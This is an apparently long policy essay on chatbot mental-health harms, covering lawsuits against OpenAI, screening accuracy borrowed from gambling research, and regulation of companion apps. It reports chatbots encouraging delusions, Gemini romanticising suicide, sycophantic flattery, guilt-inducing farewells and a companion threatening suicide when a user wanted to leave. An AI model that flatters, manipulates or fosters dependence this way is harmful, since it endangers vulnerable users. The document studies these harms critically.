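If the feature raises the risk of death from 10 to 15 per million users, *r* is 1.5 and the chance that it caused any given death is one in three. Among 100 million users, it would cause 500 extra deaths. Each of the 1,500 bereaved families would probably lose in court without other evidence, such as a chat log, because the chance exceeds one-half only when the feature more than doubles the risk. Removing a feature can therefore save many lives even if no family could win a lawsuit over it.

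Prior illness can also reduce the damages a company owes. If a chatbot made a user's existing depression worse, the company may have to pay only for the worsening. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are not legally responsible, though they make exceptions.

### The states and the Federal Trade Commission

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separately but share outside lawyers, and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints therefore don't represent eight independent investigations. Florida had brought a similar case in June.

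The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite its flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and make them dependent.

The states' suits depend less on the victims' histories than the families' suits do. Under consumer protection law, a state can usually win by showing that a company's claims were misleading, without proving that the product caused a particular death, so a victory for the states would be weak evidence about what causes suicides.

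The eight states' lawsuit against OpenAI could affect everyone who uses ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders to change how ChatGPT operates, as well as civil penalties and damages. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that policies should apply to the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI's emphasis on age is closer to targeted prevention, while the complaints about flattery concern a feature that also reaches adults.

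Companion apps face similar accusations. Mills describes a complaint that three organisations sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in January 2025. They accused Luka, the maker of Replika, of using fake testimonials, pressing users to buy upgrades and exploiting users' vulnerabilities through the app's design. The FTC does not have to act on such complaints, and it does not appear to have announced a case against Luka. In September 2025 it ordered seven other companies to provide information about their companion chatbots.

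### Whether the cases fuel a moral panic

Some people regard the lawsuits as "a moral panic based on shaky evidence" or "a lawyer-led cash grab", in the words of a *New York Times* article quoted in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026). Pierre and colleagues take a version of this view seriously because delusions have long drawn on the technology of the day, including radio and television, so some patients may talk about chatbots simply because chatbots are now everywhere.

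News coverage gives the sceptics some support. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found that 71 news articles described only 36 separate cases. Only four articles mentioned another possible explanation, and 38 left unclear whether the person had a history of mental illness. Of the 45 articles with recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit.

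Lawsuits give journalists access to chat logs and grieving families, so the worst cases get the most attention. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 reported a suicide, but several articles could describe the same death. People who benefit from chatbots seldom make the news. In the Danish records, 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their illness, compared with 38 who may have come to harm.

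But coverage that exaggerates how common a harm is can still accurately describe a faulty product. Gemini's farewell to a suicidal man would be a serious failure even if it had happened only once. Voinea and colleagues compare chatbots with Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for suicides after its publication in 1774. Unlike Goethe, who could not see which readers were in despair or rewrite their copies, chatbot companies can monitor conversations and change their products after release. Voinea and colleagues therefore hold the companies morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even though they cannot control every reply.

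## How well screening finds users at risk

Monitoring conversations helps only if a company can tell which users are in danger. Gambling companies have tried for years to identify customers at risk from their betting records, and researchers have measured how often they are correct. Any company that screens its users has to choose a risk, pick a signal of it, decide how strong the signal must be to flag someone, respond to the people it flags, and check whether the response helped them.

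### Choosing a risk and a signal

Several gambling systems try to predict self-exclusion, in which players ask a company to bar them. These predictions are easy to check because companies record every self-exclusion. But a system can predict self-exclusion well and still be poor at finding harm, because people exclude themselves for many reasons and many problem gamblers never do. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a study of players who excluded themselves for six months. Just over half had opened their accounts within the previous week, and a fifth within the previous day.

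In other studies, players fill in the PGSI and researchers compare their scores with their betting records. This is a better standard, but the volunteers may be unusual. In the 2022 study, players found the questionnaire in a casino website's "Responsible Gaming" section, which most gamblers have little reason to visit.

Screening can use simple signals. The Senet Group, a gambling industry body, drew up nine markers of harm, including failed deposits and late-night gambling. A company scores each marker from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more out of 27 triggers an intervention. At one online bookmaker, fewer than 1% of players scored that high on an average day.

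Newer systems use machine learning to find patterns in past records that go with gambling problems. Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, report that these systems use from fewer than ten markers to more than 100. Betting records still leave out a lot, because the company usually can't see the player's income or debts.

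A chatbot company can read a lot about a user's life, but it has to interpret what it reads. Someone who writes about wanting to die may be suicidal or may be working on a novel.

### Why high accuracy can mean little

Companies have claimed accuracy of more than 80%, 87% and more than 90% for their systems that flag problem gamblers. Ghaharian and colleagues note that nobody has independently reviewed these claims, and that accuracy is a misleading measure. If 10% of players have a problem, a program that flags nobody is 90% accurate.

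Three other measures are more useful:

- Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the screen flags.
- Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right.

Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, show how far accuracy and sensitivity can diverge. They tried five methods on customers of a North American gambling website, leaving out people who only played the lottery:

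| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67% | 52% | 23% |
| Decision tree | 75% | 31% | 24% |
| Random forest | 82% | 10% | 27% |
| Gradient boosting | 83% | 17% | 36% |
| Support vector machine | 83% | 3% | 17% |

About 17% of these players were problem gamblers, so flagging nobody would have been about 83% accurate, as good as any of the five methods. Logistic regression, the simplest method, found the most problem gamblers. But only 23% of the players it flagged were problem gamblers, hardly better than the 17% that random picking would give.

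The program's AUC, a common summary measure, was more impressive at 0.789. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen problem gambler gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other player, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It measures how well a program ranks people, but a company still has to choose a threshold for treating someone as at risk and accept the resulting mistakes.

These estimates are rough because the researchers tested the methods on only about 190 players. Auer works for Neccton, which sells a risk-scoring system, so he had no obvious reason to make the results look this modest.

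*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got better results with 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. The University of Sydney's summary gives a sensitivity of 65–76%, a specificity of 71–84% and a precision of 33–50%. Thirty days of betting records worked about as well as six months, so a company could start screening soon after a customer joins. Asking customers how satisfied they were with their gambling, and how many betting accounts they held, raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85. A chatbot company might learn more from one or two well-chosen questions than from months of extra logs.

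Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, because it depends on how common the problem is. For a screen with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 40% of flags are correct if 16% of customers are problem gamblers, but only 16% of flags are correct if 5% of customers are.

### A worked example with one million users

The most serious chatbot harms are much rarer than problem gambling. Suppose a company screens a million users, and 0.15% of them are at risk, the same as OpenAI's weekly estimate for signs of suicidal planning. That makes 1,500 people at risk and 998,500 who are not. If the screen has 90% sensitivity, it finds 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. The number of false alarms depends on its specificity:

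| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk whom the screen finds | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | 999 |
| Precision | 12% | 57% |

These accuracy figures are invented and are better than the gambling results, yet at 99% specificity, seven of every eight flags are still wrong. Cutting the share of safe users wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would make most flags right, but a company that did this by raising the threshold would also miss more people at risk.

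False alarms also build up over time. If the company screened the same users every week and its mistakes were independent, a screen with 99% specificity would wrongly flag 41% of safe users at least once a year. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag 5%. If the mistakes tended to fall on the same people, fewer users would be wrongly flagged, but each of them would be flagged more often.

Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of 36 hypothetical screening tools. The tools participants considered ready for real use averaged about 74% sensitivity and 69% specificity, which most existing gambling systems did not reach. When judging how well a tool worked, participants were more bothered by missed problem gamblers than by false alarms.

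But the charts showed only percentages and, by design, omitted how common gambling problems are. Applying the same standard to the million chatbot users would identify about 1,100 people at risk and produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Participants might have been less tolerant of false alarms if they had seen those numbers.

### What gambling companies do with a flag

Large online gambling companies in Britain contacted customers 5.2 million times from January to March 2026, 32% more than a year earlier, according to the Gambling Commission. Most contacts were automated, and direct contacts fell by 9%. Several companies had adjusted their algorithms, which produced more automated messages, so the increase does not show that more gamblers were in trouble or that more got help.

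Personalised feedback, such as telling players how much they have lost, does seem to work. Wheaton, Collard and Nairn (2024), in *Innovation, transition, change*, reviewed 142 academic papers and found that it reduces the time and money players spend. Feedback by telephone or email appeared to have the largest effect. If the direct contacts that British companies cut back on included phone calls, the companies may have switched to a cheaper but less effective method.

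Hardly anyone sets a deposit limit. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31% set one. Among the heaviest gamblers, those who set a limit cut their spending more than those who did not, but they may also have been keener to cut down. In another study, messages encouraging people to set a limit raised the share who did so from 0.08% to 0.71%, which still left more than 99% of customers without one. Wheaton and colleagues add that people who want to spend more can easily get around their limits.

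Self-exclusion helps some people for a while. The *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools* review reports that about a third of people in one multi-venue scheme broke their own ban. In a study of online poker players, more than two-thirds returned to gambling after their first self-exclusion. Another study found that self-excluders spent less than similar players a year after their exclusion ended, except for heavier gamblers who had excluded themselves for less than three months.

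Screening helps users only if someone acts on the flags. In one study of gambling venues, staff responded appropriately to only 7% of players who showed signs of a problem. *What do they say they are doing?*, an analysis of 52 Swedish gambling companies' plans for protecting customers, found extensive monitoring but little proactive contact. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that OpenAI similarly failed to act on messages its software had flagged.

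### Checking what gamblers can afford

In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to phase in financial risk assessments, which supply some of the information that betting records lack. The assessments draw on the credit data that lenders use, and are meant to identify high-spending customers in financial difficulties (Rhodes, 2026, *Financial risk assessments update*). According to *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026), the commission planned to confirm the first stage's timetable at the end of the year.

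In the second stage of a pilot, companies could not match about 3% of assessments to a credit record, down from 5% in the first stage. Another 3% produced a "thin file", with little information and nothing adverse. The Gambling Commission treats thin files as showing no financial risk, but a 19-year-old can be in serious trouble without much of a credit history. Evans (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme* that weak identity checks by gambling companies also undermined the pilot.

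The regulator estimated in 2025 that only one in 1,000 online accounts would meet any "friction", according to Vixio's *UK Commission Says Risk Assessments Overwhelmingly Frictionless*. That addresses customers' fear of having to send in their bank statements, but it doesn't measure how many people the checks would protect. The Finnish spending study found that many problem gamblers are not among the biggest spenders, so a check on high spenders will miss them.

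### Questionnaires and distress detection for chatbots

The simplest way to screen chatbot users is to ask them questions. Gambling research gives some idea of how accurate a good questionnaire can be. *Opportunity Costs or Not?* found that the ten-question Short Gambling Harms Screen identified at-risk and problem gamblers with 88% sensitivity and 84% specificity. That is impressive for such a short screen, but its accuracy was measured against another questionnaire that the same people had filled in.

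That accuracy would be far too low for a rare danger. A questionnaire this accurate would produce about 160,000 false alarms among the million users in the worked example, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A questionnaire at sign-up would also miss anyone who became vulnerable while using the chatbot.

Chatbot companies can instead use classifiers, programs that sort messages or conversations into categories such as "possible suicide risk". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such system. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If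 the reviewers agree that it looks serious, the contact gets a short message that mentions self-harm but includes no chat transcript.

The announcement gives no error rate for the software or the reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the system misses. Human review should reduce false alarms. Suppose reviewers checked all 11,335 flags from the 99%-specificity screen, confirming 90% of the correct ones and rejecting 95% of the false ones. Precision would rise from 12% to about 71%, but the number of people missed would almost double, from 150 to 285. If that many flags came in every week, checking them at ten minutes each would take 47 full-time reviewers. A small team could handle a large number of enrolled users only with a much stricter threshold for flagging, which would miss more people.

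Trusted Contact also depends on people signing up before they are in crisis. If they are as reluctant to sign up as gamblers are to set deposit limits, very few will. The most isolated users may have nobody to nominate.

Parents can get similar alerts about their teenager, but only if they have already linked their account to the teenager's. A teenager in distress does not have to choose a contact, but can open another, unlinked account.

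### Predicting who is under 18

Age is easier to check than suicidal intent, and it determines which version of ChatGPT a user gets. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the user's stated age. If the system classifies a user as under 18, or the result is uncertain, it restricts content such as romantic role-play and depictions of self-harm. An adult can correct a mistake by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

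OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate here either, but the press has reported one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be about 12 million young people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults being wrongly placed in the teenage version, but it is not clear how often this happens.

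Because minors are common among users, even an imperfect system for detecting them can be right about most of the users it flags. If one user in eight is under 18, a system with 88% sensitivity and 95% specificity (the 95% is a guess) would be right in about 70% of the cases it flagged. But being under 18 is only a rough sign that a user is at risk. Most teenagers who use ChatGPT are not in crisis, and several of the patients in the published case reports were adults.

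How a company corrects screening errors also matters. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, parents cannot verify a teenager's age for them. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version has a good reason to prove their age, but a 15-year-old in the adult version may be happy to stay there.

### Finding out whether screening helped

A company can easily misjudge whether its messages to flagged users work. If it messages gamblers after their worst week of the year, most will lose less the following week with or without the message. To measure the effect, the company would have to withhold the message from some flagged players at random, or compare players just above the threshold for flagging with those just below it. Withholding help from suicidal users would be unethical, but a company could still compare two reasonable responses, such as a helpline number and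 an offer to help the user write to a friend.

Sensitivity is especially hard to measure. Reviewing the flagged users shows how many were flagged correctly, but not how many at-risk users the screen missed. In the worked example, it missed 150 among the 988,665 people it did not flag. Reviewers would have to examine about 6,600 of those people to find one missed case, which would mean reading the private conversations of thousands of people who are not at risk.

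Murch and colleagues note that screening programs tend to get worse after launch as the population changes. Ghaharian and colleagues add that systems that screen gamblers often do not transfer well from one company to another. A chatbot classifier might need retesting whenever a new model changes how people talk to the chatbot.

A screening system may also work better for some groups than for others. Auer and Griffiths found that their random forest method was similarly accurate in every age group, but it identified only 10% of problem gamblers overall. A fairness check should compare how many people at risk the system misses in each group.

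### Privacy, stigma and evasion

Better screening usually requires more personal information. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI conceded that its age checks were "a privacy compromise for adults" but considered them worthwhile. Scanning for distress is more intrusive, since people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Someone who fears a stranger will read the conversation may stop confiding in the chatbot, which could be a loss if they have no one else to talk to.

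Labels can also put people off. Wheaton and colleagues argue that talk of "responsible gambling" stigmatises people who are harmed by implying that they were irresponsible. The *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools* review found that few people use the tools, partly because they see them as meant for gamblers who already have a problem. Calling a chatbot feature a tool for "at-risk users" would probably put people off using it too.

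Screening also gives people a reason to evade it. Some gamblers excluded by casinos went to others in neighbouring jurisdictions. A suicidal user who learns that certain words set off an alert can avoid those words, present the conversation as fiction or switch to another chatbot. Screening would then miss some of the people it is most important to find.

### When the company profits from the people it flags

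Gambling companies earn a large share of their money from the customers a good screen would identify. The *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools* review reports that the researchers who found the 7% response rate suggested this kind of conflict of interest as an explanation.

The same data can be used to detect harmful gambling and to personalise promotions. The Australian Communications and Media Authority's *AI and interactive gambling* (2026) found gambling companies using AI for both. In the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*, the public health researcher Zahra Shakeri warns that a model built to detect risk could also identify the players most responsive to promotions.

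Regulators can punish the worst failures. Ghaharian and colleagues cite a fine of about £0.7 million for Corbett Bookmakers, partly because it had not recognized that a customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days might be at risk. Such cases are obvious in hindsight, but it is much harder to prove that a company set its threshold for flagging users slightly too high because each extra flag would have cost it money.

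The conflict may be weaker for a chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee, because its heaviest users cost more to serve but pay no more. It would be stronger for a companion app that sells upgrades to its most attached users. Either way, an outside body could set the threshold, or at least test the system on data the company has not seen.

### When a mild response is enough

False alarms matter less if the response is cheap and mild. Let *b* be the benefit of a response to someone at risk and *c* its cost to someone who is not. At 99% specificity, the worked example has 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false alarms, so responding does more good than harm if:

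1,350*b* > 9,985*c*

The benefit must be at least 7.4 times the burden. A helpline number that takes two seconds to dismiss would easily meet that threshold if it occasionally saved a life, but a police visit or a locked account might not. The University of Sydney summary similarly recommends using flags to offer proportionate support rather than to label customers as problem gamblers.

This is a good reply to people who reject screening because most flags are wrong. But it assumes that the mild response does some good, and mild responses often do very little. The slogan "take time to think" had no detectable effect on gamblers, and if *b* is zero, even a slight burden on users outweighs it. People who get repeated false alarms may also learn to ignore the message before they need it.

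The argument also weakens the case for screening at all. A company can set a lower threshold for a milder response until, as Ghaharian and colleagues point out, everyone gets it, which makes the prevention population-wide rather than targeted. Screening can still improve the timing, since a helpline number may work better just after someone mentions suicide than as a permanent link at the bottom of the screen. Otherwise, a company needs to know who is at risk mainly when it plans to do something most users would not want, such as contacting a relative, which is also when a false alarm does the most damage.

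## Design limits that apply to every user

A company does not need to know who is at risk if it changes its chatbot for everyone. Several governments now require such changes or have proposed them, mostly through five kinds of limit. Each has a rough equivalent in gambling:

| Limit | How it might reduce harm | Closest gambling measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that the chatbot is a machine | Users stop believing that it has feelings for them | Displaying a game's odds | Weak, since people get attached to chatbots they know are machines |
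| Break reminders | Users notice how long they have been chatting | Pop-up messages during play | Weak for chatbots and mixed for gambling |
| Bans on manipulative farewells and rewards for returning | Stopping becomes easier | Ending slow withdrawals | Farewells keep people chatting, but their effect on harm is unknown |
| Limits on simulated affection | Users become less attached | Slowing games down | One good trial found less attachment but no gain in emotional health |
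| Limits on memory | The relationship feels less continuous | Restricting how companies use betting records | The same trial found little effect |

Lawmakers have been readiest to adopt notices and reminders, which leave the chatbot's behaviour almost unchanged and have little evidence behind them.

### What companion apps contain

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five of the most popular companion apps as they were in November 2025. A researcher followed the same script in each app, which included creating a character, trying the features, buying a subscription and returning after breaks of 4 and 25 hours. Two researchers then independently noted manipulative design and ways in which the character seemed human. The script also included telling the character that the user was about to unsubscribe and delete the app:

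| App | Daily reward | Relationship levels | Times the character seemed to have feelings or other inner states | Response to the farewell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | No | No | 8 | Slightly guilt-inducing, then the character walked away |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | 7 | "Why would you do that?" |
| Nomi | No | No | 9 | "Wait, please don't go!" |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | 14 | A picture of the character looking blank |
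| Replika | Yes | Yes | 23 | Asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats |

Linky borrows directly from gambling, with slot machine games and cards of random rarity that users can buy with in-app currency. It also puts the daily reward on the subscription page, so users who collect it see the offer to subscribe.

The audit shows that these features are common, but it does not show how they affect people. It covers only the first days of use and one farewell per app, and a higher count does not mean a more harmful product.

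*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) covers longer relationships, drawing on interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chat logs. Companions coaxed them into staying and begged for their love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their companions online, so the study can't show how often companions behave this way.

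### Notices and break reminders

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but exempts some products, such as customer service bots. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this test. The law firm suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway, because injured users can sue.

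New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice that the companion is not human, even if no user could mistake it for a person. Companies must show the notice at the start of a user's first conversation each day and every three hours if the conversation continues. BBB National Programs' *AI Chatbot Companions* describes a similar law in Washington State, HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It also requires companies to stop their chatbots from contradicting the notice, which is useful because the notice does little good if the chatbot then talks as though it were human.

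Notices that identify an AI can prevent deception on platforms such as Linky, where Rauh and colleagues could not always tell whether a message came from another user or an AI character. But such notices are unlikely to prevent attachment. Many people in the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots said goodbye to the chatbot even though they knew it was an AI.

SB 243 requires break reminders every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors. In the earlier hypothetical example, in which people use a chatbot for an average of an hour a day, a three-hour reminder would reach only about 5% of users on a given day, even if everyone did all their chatting in one sitting. An hourly reminder would reach about 37%.

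A usage reminder that reaches only heavy users is fine if it works, but similar messages have had mixed results at best with gamblers. Eom, Renner and Chinn object in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) that usage warnings rest on the assumption that people are rational and will stop once informed.

A bill in the US Congress states that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, which suggests another reason for breaks. The Turkish case fits this, since Gemini first directed the man to hotlines and later romanticised suicide. If long conversations are the problem, a break reminder would help only if the user started a new conversation afterwards.

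SB 243 also requires a suicide protocol for all users. Operators must try to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report how many referrals they made in the previous year. Those figures won't measure whether the protocol made anyone safer.

### Farewells and rewards for returning

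Earlier versions of California's SB 243 went further than the final law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a 2025 version that would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), the July version still targeted strategies that manipulate users emotionally to maximise engagement, and required regular notices for all users. The final law does not limit such strategies.

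The limit on rewards was too broad because it also covered "encouraging increased engagement", which a chatbot does when it asks an interesting question. A narrower ban on random rewards and on replies that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye would be easier to obey and enforce.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026 and not yet law, offers a better model for such a ban. Its Article 9 names particular designs, including notifications that pull minors back to a service and mechanisms that make users return regularly or lose benefits. The article would apply to social media and video platforms, but a daily reward in a companion app works much like these mechanisms.

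The evidence is stronger for banning manipulative farewells than for banning random rewards. Experiments have shown that such farewells keep ordinary people chatting, whereas the case for banning the rewards is based mainly on their resemblance to gambling. Users would lose little from either ban.

### Simulated affection and the test for dependence

China has the broadest rule on simulated affection. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* reports that since 15 July 2026, AI tools may not "excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction" or damage users' real relationships. Companion chatbots must also undergo safety evaluations.

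Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act takes a similar approach for minors. It covers both companions and general chatbots, according to Roeingh (2026) in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They must also assess the risks before release and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, monitor them afterwards.

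Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Her statement goes further than the proposal, which does not ban emotional engagement.

Roeingh mainly objects that nobody can say where attachment becomes dependency. A companion might tell a lonely child that it missed them, promise to always be there and invite them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but together they could lead the child to rely on the companion instead of other people. Roeingh also worries that Article 14 does not expressly address training, which can produce such behaviour unintentionally.

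The gap over training may matter less than Roeingh suggests, because Article 14 covers the system's behaviour. A company would have to correct a chatbot that fosters dependency even if its training were the cause.

The vagueness is a more serious problem, because a company must be able to check whether it complies. Suppose a regulator used the four-week trial's sign of "dependency formation", which about 25% of people showed with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a company would need to test each version on about 1,700 people. A large company could do that easily, but a start-up could not. Testing on children would also raise ethical problems, because it might make them dependent.

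A list of banned behaviours would be easier to check. It could include some of Roeingh's examples of where ordinary use may turn into reliance, such as a companion that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from other people. Companies would eventually find tactics missing from the list, so a general rule against creating dependency would still be useful as a backstop.

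A rule also should not make chatbots as impersonal as possible, because some people in the trial felt worse after saying goodbye to the most impersonal version.

### The problem of memory

Memory can deepen attachment, but it can also help protect someone in danger. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has been thinking about suicide, and on Tuesday asks it to help her write affectionate letters to her friends. A chatbot that remembers Monday's conversation should recognise a possible warning sign, while one that doesn't may just help with the letters. But the same memory would also let it bring up her favourite song or an argument with her mother, which would make it seem more like somebody who knows her.

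Article 14 would, by default, stop chatbots from using information from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations. According to the proposal, this is because persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Roeingh notes that the article makes an exception for information necessary for safety, which should allow the chatbot to remember what the girl said on Monday.

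The exception is hard to put into practice because the company has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. If it saves only messages that its software flags as dangerous, it is relying on screening, which makes mistakes. Software that catches 90% of suicidal disclosures would fail to save one in ten. It would also miss a boy who sleeps a little less each week and gradually stops mentioning his friends, if no single message sounds alarming. If the company instead keeps everything, it accumulates the sensitive information that the rule is meant to limit.

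One solution would be to keep a separate safety record, perhaps containing only a short note that the girl mentioned suicide on Monday. The note would make the chatbot more careful but give it nothing to use in small talk. An inspector could test this by mentioning both suicidal thoughts and a pet's name in one conversation, then starting a new one. In the second conversation, the chatbot should take account of the suicidal thoughts but be unable to give the pet's name.

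Remembering is also useful only if the chatbot then responds well, which ChatGPT allegedly failed to do in the Raine case.

Betting records raise a similar problem, since gambling companies can use them to protect players or to target them. A regulator could restrict how companies use these records and still let companies keep them.

The benefit of limiting chatbot memory is also uncertain, because memory made little difference in the four-week trial. But some companies clearly expect users to value it. Eom and colleagues note that Character.AI charges for access to memory. The audit found that Paradot announced it was creating memories, then showed a sales pitch when a user tried to view them. On present evidence, a ban on manipulative farewells should come before a ban on memory.

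### Rules for everyone and rules for minors

Most of the stronger limits apply only to minors, which makes age a rough marker of vulnerability:

| Rule | For every user | Extra rules for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human; suicide protocol | Notice in all cases; break reminder every three hours; measures against sexual content |
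| New York's 2025 law | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | None |
| Washington's HB 2225 | Notice at the start and every three hours | Notice every hour |
| China's rules | Ban on inducing emotional dependence | Restrictions on AI romance |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | None for users who have shown that they are adults | Limits on simulated relationships and memory; access through parental tools |

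Rules for minors can still affect many adults. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the European obligations apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. SB 243, by contrast, gives extra protection only to users the operator knows are minors.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 125,000 of them under 18. If the company knows that 60% of this group are minors, California's approach leaves the other 50,000 without the extra protection but restricts no adults. If 70% of adults prove their age and no minor passes as an adult, the European approach protects all 125,000 minors but also restricts 262,500 adults, who would make up about two-thirds of the restricted users.

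California's approach discourages companies from finding out how old their users are, while the European approach encourages them to check everyone's age, with the errors and loss of privacy that age prediction involves.

Age is easier to define in law than loneliness, and most people accept stricter rules for children. But the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old very differently, and in Chen and Hiniker's study, the users whose companion chatbots begged them to stay were all adults.

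European institutions also disagree about which limits to set for minors. The KIDS Act would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts but would let them use AI companions if a parent controlled access. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* proposes a stricter minimum age for companions of 16, or 13 with parental consent. Britain plans to restrict some functions rather than access. According to Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, the government wants to keep under-18s away from chatbots built for sexual role-play and to restrict similar "intimate functionalities" on general chatbots.

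### The case for targeted safeguards

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes many of these limits. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for regulation, but argues that lawmakers are copying failed social media policies, which cut children off from a technology's benefits without dealing with its risks.

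ITIF wants devices to have an optional "child flag" that parents would set once. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block children from that content. Chatbot companies would not need to collect more personal information, and adults would not need to prove their age. ITIF also favours better parental controls, measures to address conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts, and more research. It opposes age checks for all users, bans for all minors, warning labels and legal time limits.

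ITIF has a good argument that families differ. One teenager may use a chatbot to practise a difficult conversation, while another stays up all night talking to a virtual boyfriend. Parents can respond to these differences in a way that a law usually can't. ITIF's doubts about warning labels are also consistent with the poor results of gambling slogans. Its opposition to time limits is harder to defend, since strict personal limits on alcohol in Sweden held down heavy drinking.

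Ambrose praises a bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz for letting parents disable rewards and push notifications, so ITIF and supporters of universal limits both think that some children would be better off without these features. They disagree about whether the features should be on until a parent objects.

Gambling research suggests that this default matters a great deal, because hardly any gamblers set a deposit limit. Parents may be more eager to protect their children than gamblers are to restrain themselves, but many don't know what their children are doing. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey in which 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general AI tools at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in helping their children use AI. Some children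 may have exaggerated, but Galissaire reasonably concludes that companies should bear the main responsibility.

Parental controls also do nothing to protect adults. ITIF's advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is hard to reconcile with the case reports of chatbots that encouraged delusions.

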